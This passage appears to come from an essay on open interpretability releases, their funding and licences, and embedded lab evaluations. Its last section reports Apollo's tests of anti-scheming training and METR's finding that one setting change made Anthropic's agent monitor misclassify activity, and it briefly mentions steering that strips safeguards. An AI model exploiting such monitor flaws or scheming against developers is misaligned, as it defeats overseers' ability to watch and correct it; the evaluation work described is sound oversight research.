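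In January 2025 Goodfire published the dictionaries behind Ember, for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire didn't mention in the announcement that it had removed features from the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, so people who read only the announcement could easily assume the dictionary was complete. The company directed readers to example notebooks that used Ember. This makes commercial sense, because few researchers can run a 70-billion-parameter model themselves, and a free dictionary gives them a reason to pay someone who can.

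By February 2026 Goodfire had stopped supporting the preview and its programming interface. Experiments that relied on the hosted service, such as the test in which a brand identity feature led a Llama model to write a scam email, became difficult or impossible to repeat in their original form. The downloaded dictionaries still worked, and AuditBench used one that year to look for hidden behaviours in 56 models. When others need to check research, a file they can keep is more useful than a better service that may close.

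Goodfire now sells Silico, a platform on which an AI agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, gives the price for businesses as $1,000 per user per month, or $60,000 a year for a group of five. Projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can cost more than a million dollars. The company planned discounts and grants for safety researchers, and many university groups would probably need them.

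Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico as a way to understand, debug and design models. Most paying customers presumably want their models to work better, so the company's income depends on a use of interpretability that some people worry could speed up capabilities. That income could pay for safety research that has no customers.

Goodfire also benefits from what others release. In September 2026 the non-profit institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's fully open training data and code to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire couldn't have done this with only a model's weights.

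On 16 November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which Anthropic already backed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal.

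People who had downloaded the Llama dictionaries would have kept their copies after a sale. But the buyer would have decided whether Goodfire published anything more, and OpenAI's handling of its GPT-4 dictionary suggests the buyer might have kept the most useful work private. Groups that rely on a start-up for new artifacts take this risk even when the start-up wants to share.

### What keeps Neuronpedia running

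Decode Research, which has no product to protect, gives away Neuronpedia's code and data and relies on grants and donations. Johnny Lin started the site in 2023 as a reference for GPT-2's neurons, using data and code from OpenAI. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) thanks three grant-making funds for their support: the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Decode also accepts public donations through Ashgro, an organisation that hosts the project. At one point the donation page named only one donor, so small gifts probably cover little of the cost.

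Decode doesn't give a figure for upkeep in either place, but storage is unlikely to be the main expense. At a typical cloud price of two US cents per gigabyte per month, five terabytes would cost about $1,200 a year. Letting visitors run and steer models costs more. One GPU rented at $2 an hour would cost about $17,500 a year if it ran continuously, and the site offers several models.

Engineers' time is probably the largest cost. Preparing Neuronpedia's code for release in 2025 took two months, and the team paused most other major changes to do it. Lin wrote that limited engineering time was holding up collaborations with researchers, and that he expected the team to keep doing most of the work in the near term even after outsiders could contribute. The work continues after a release because researchers keep inventing new kinds of tool. Between May and October 2026, Neuronpedia announced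 support for natural language autoencoders and two versions of the Jacobian lens, as well as a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads and a new engine for running models.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both present tools through the site, which saves them from building and maintaining their own public websites. They would have good reason to help pay for it, but several funders would be safer than one, because a host that depended on a single laboratory might hesitate to publish results that embarrassed it.

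Open licensing also protects users if the money runs out. Anyone can download the data and run a private copy of the site, and Lin invites start-ups to build products from the code. If Decode closed, another group could take over without asking permission. But someone would have to pay the engineers, and links in published papers would break unless the new host kept the old web address.

### Three sets of terms

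The main releases come with very different conditions:

| Release | Terms | What users must do or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | CC-BY-4.0 | Credit the source and note any changes |
| Neuronpedia's code and data | MIT licence | Keep the copyright and licence notice in copies |
| Qwen-Scope | A caution on the download page | Avoid non-scientific use of interpretability tools to interfere with model capabilities, and avoid producing harmful content |

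The licences for Neuronpedia's code and Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries allow commercial use and don't restrict the user's purpose. A company could build a paid steering service from Neuronpedia's code, or use a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary to improve a product. It would still have to follow Google's separate terms for Gemma 3 itself, which prohibit a list of harmful uses, because the dictionary's licence doesn't override them.

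The caution for *Qwen-Scope* is stricter and much less clear. It bans interference with model capabilities, as well as harmful content that violates public order, good morals or "socialist core values", such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory and incendiary material. Anyone who breaks the rules automatically loses permission to use the tools, and the project's owner reserves the right to interpret the rules.

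The same page recommends the dictionaries for steering models and for "model training and optimization". Suppose a company uses a Qwen-Scope feature to stop its customer service chatbot from slipping into Chinese. A strict reader could call this forbidden interference, because the purpose is commercial and the change affects what the model can do. Yet the Qwen team demonstrates this use in its own report. The team probably meant to ban only sabotage and the removal of safeguards, but the wording isn't that narrow.

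### Whether anyone could enforce the Qwen caution

Alibaba would have to notice a violation before it could enforce the caution. This would be hard because private steering leaves no public record, and a company that uses features during training can release the finished model without the dictionary.

Alibaba would then need a legal basis for a claim. The law is unsettled on whether anyone can own copyright in a set of learned numbers, and a contract claim usually requires that the user agreed to the terms. A notice at the bottom of a download page is weaker evidence of agreement than a form the user has to accept. Courts in many countries also interpret unclear standard terms against whoever wrote them, so relying on the phrase about capabilities would be risky. Alibaba would also have to identify the user and find a court with power over them.

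The caution would be easier to enforce against someone who republishes the files. If a person uploads a modified dictionary with instructions for removing a model's safeguards, Alibaba can ask the website to take it down without filing a lawsuit, although other people may already have copies.

The caution mostly deters people who were unlikely to cause harm. A university lawyer or a large company's compliance team may reject the dictionaries because it is unclear what counts as interference, and a small business might avoid a harmless repair for the same reason. Safety researchers studying how steering weakens refusals have a scientific purpose, but they may be unsure whether they can publish the harmful replies they collect.

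The Qwen team could reduce these side effects by naming the uses it wants to ban, such as removing safeguards from a model offered to the public, and by stating that ordinary product repairs are allowed. Narrower terms still wouldn't stop determined attackers, but they would give honest users fewer reasons to avoid the release.

### Credit for datasets and tools

Academic careers depend heavily on papers and citations, which are a poor way to reward work on artifacts. The Qwen team asks people who use its dictionaries to cite a technical report with 18 authors. Those citations credit the people who took part in the original project, but not someone who spends the following year correcting labels or fixing broken files.

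Licences don't secure credit that counts in hiring. CC-BY-4.0 requires people who share a file to credit its source, but a line in a download folder is enough, and hiring committees don't count such lines. The MIT licence only requires copies to keep the copyright and licence notice.

Some projects acknowledge contributors more fully. In its announcement of circuit-tracer, Anthropic credits the library's developers, their mentors, Decode and the Gemma Scope project. Neuronpedia once tried rewarding contributors by turning neuron labelling into a game with leaderboards and collectibles. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. The high scores suggest that volunteers can do good work without academic credit, but a game is unlikely to persuade anyone to spend years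 maintaining a dataset.

One practical improvement would be to give each version of each file a permanent identifier and its own list of contributors. A paper could then cite the exact dictionary it used and credit the people who trained, labelled or repaired that version. Universities and funders would still have to decide to count such citations.

### Inviting outsiders in

A laboratory that won't publish artifacts for its production models can let selected outsiders study those models under supervision. OpenAI did this with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In 2025 they together tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers.

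In 2026 some evaluators began working inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case, in which one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made the activity much less likely to be monitored. A published dictionary for Claude wouldn't have revealed the flaw, which METR said was very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

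Laboratories worry that visiting evaluators will learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommend supervised access, company-owned devices and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They point out that an evaluator under strict enough rules could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. On-site work can also be safer than remote access to activations or weights, because attackers could steal an outside evaluator's login details.

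The access so far is narrower than this model suggests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems fair, and the recent purchase talks give Goodfire a further reason to stay on good terms with the company it is assessing.

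Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. The agreed materials don't explicitly include activations. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

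The strictest limit is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public report will cover only released ones. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce says its access is not the "employee-like" access that Altman promised in September. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

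According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo Research staff will spend four months each at OpenAI. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can publish something an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they have independent evidence for it.

These arrangements can give a few people access to models that open releases don't cover, but nobody else can rerun their experiments. They could still help the much larger group of researchers who study open models. An outside panel could choose 50 published claims about how open models work and ask an embedded team to test each one on a production model. If 40 held, researchers would have good reason to keep using open models as substitutes. If only 10 did, funders would know that better access would be more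 useful than another free dictionary for Gemma or Llama. The laboratory could publish the count without revealing weights, activations or features, but terms like Transluce's would allow this only for models the public can already use.
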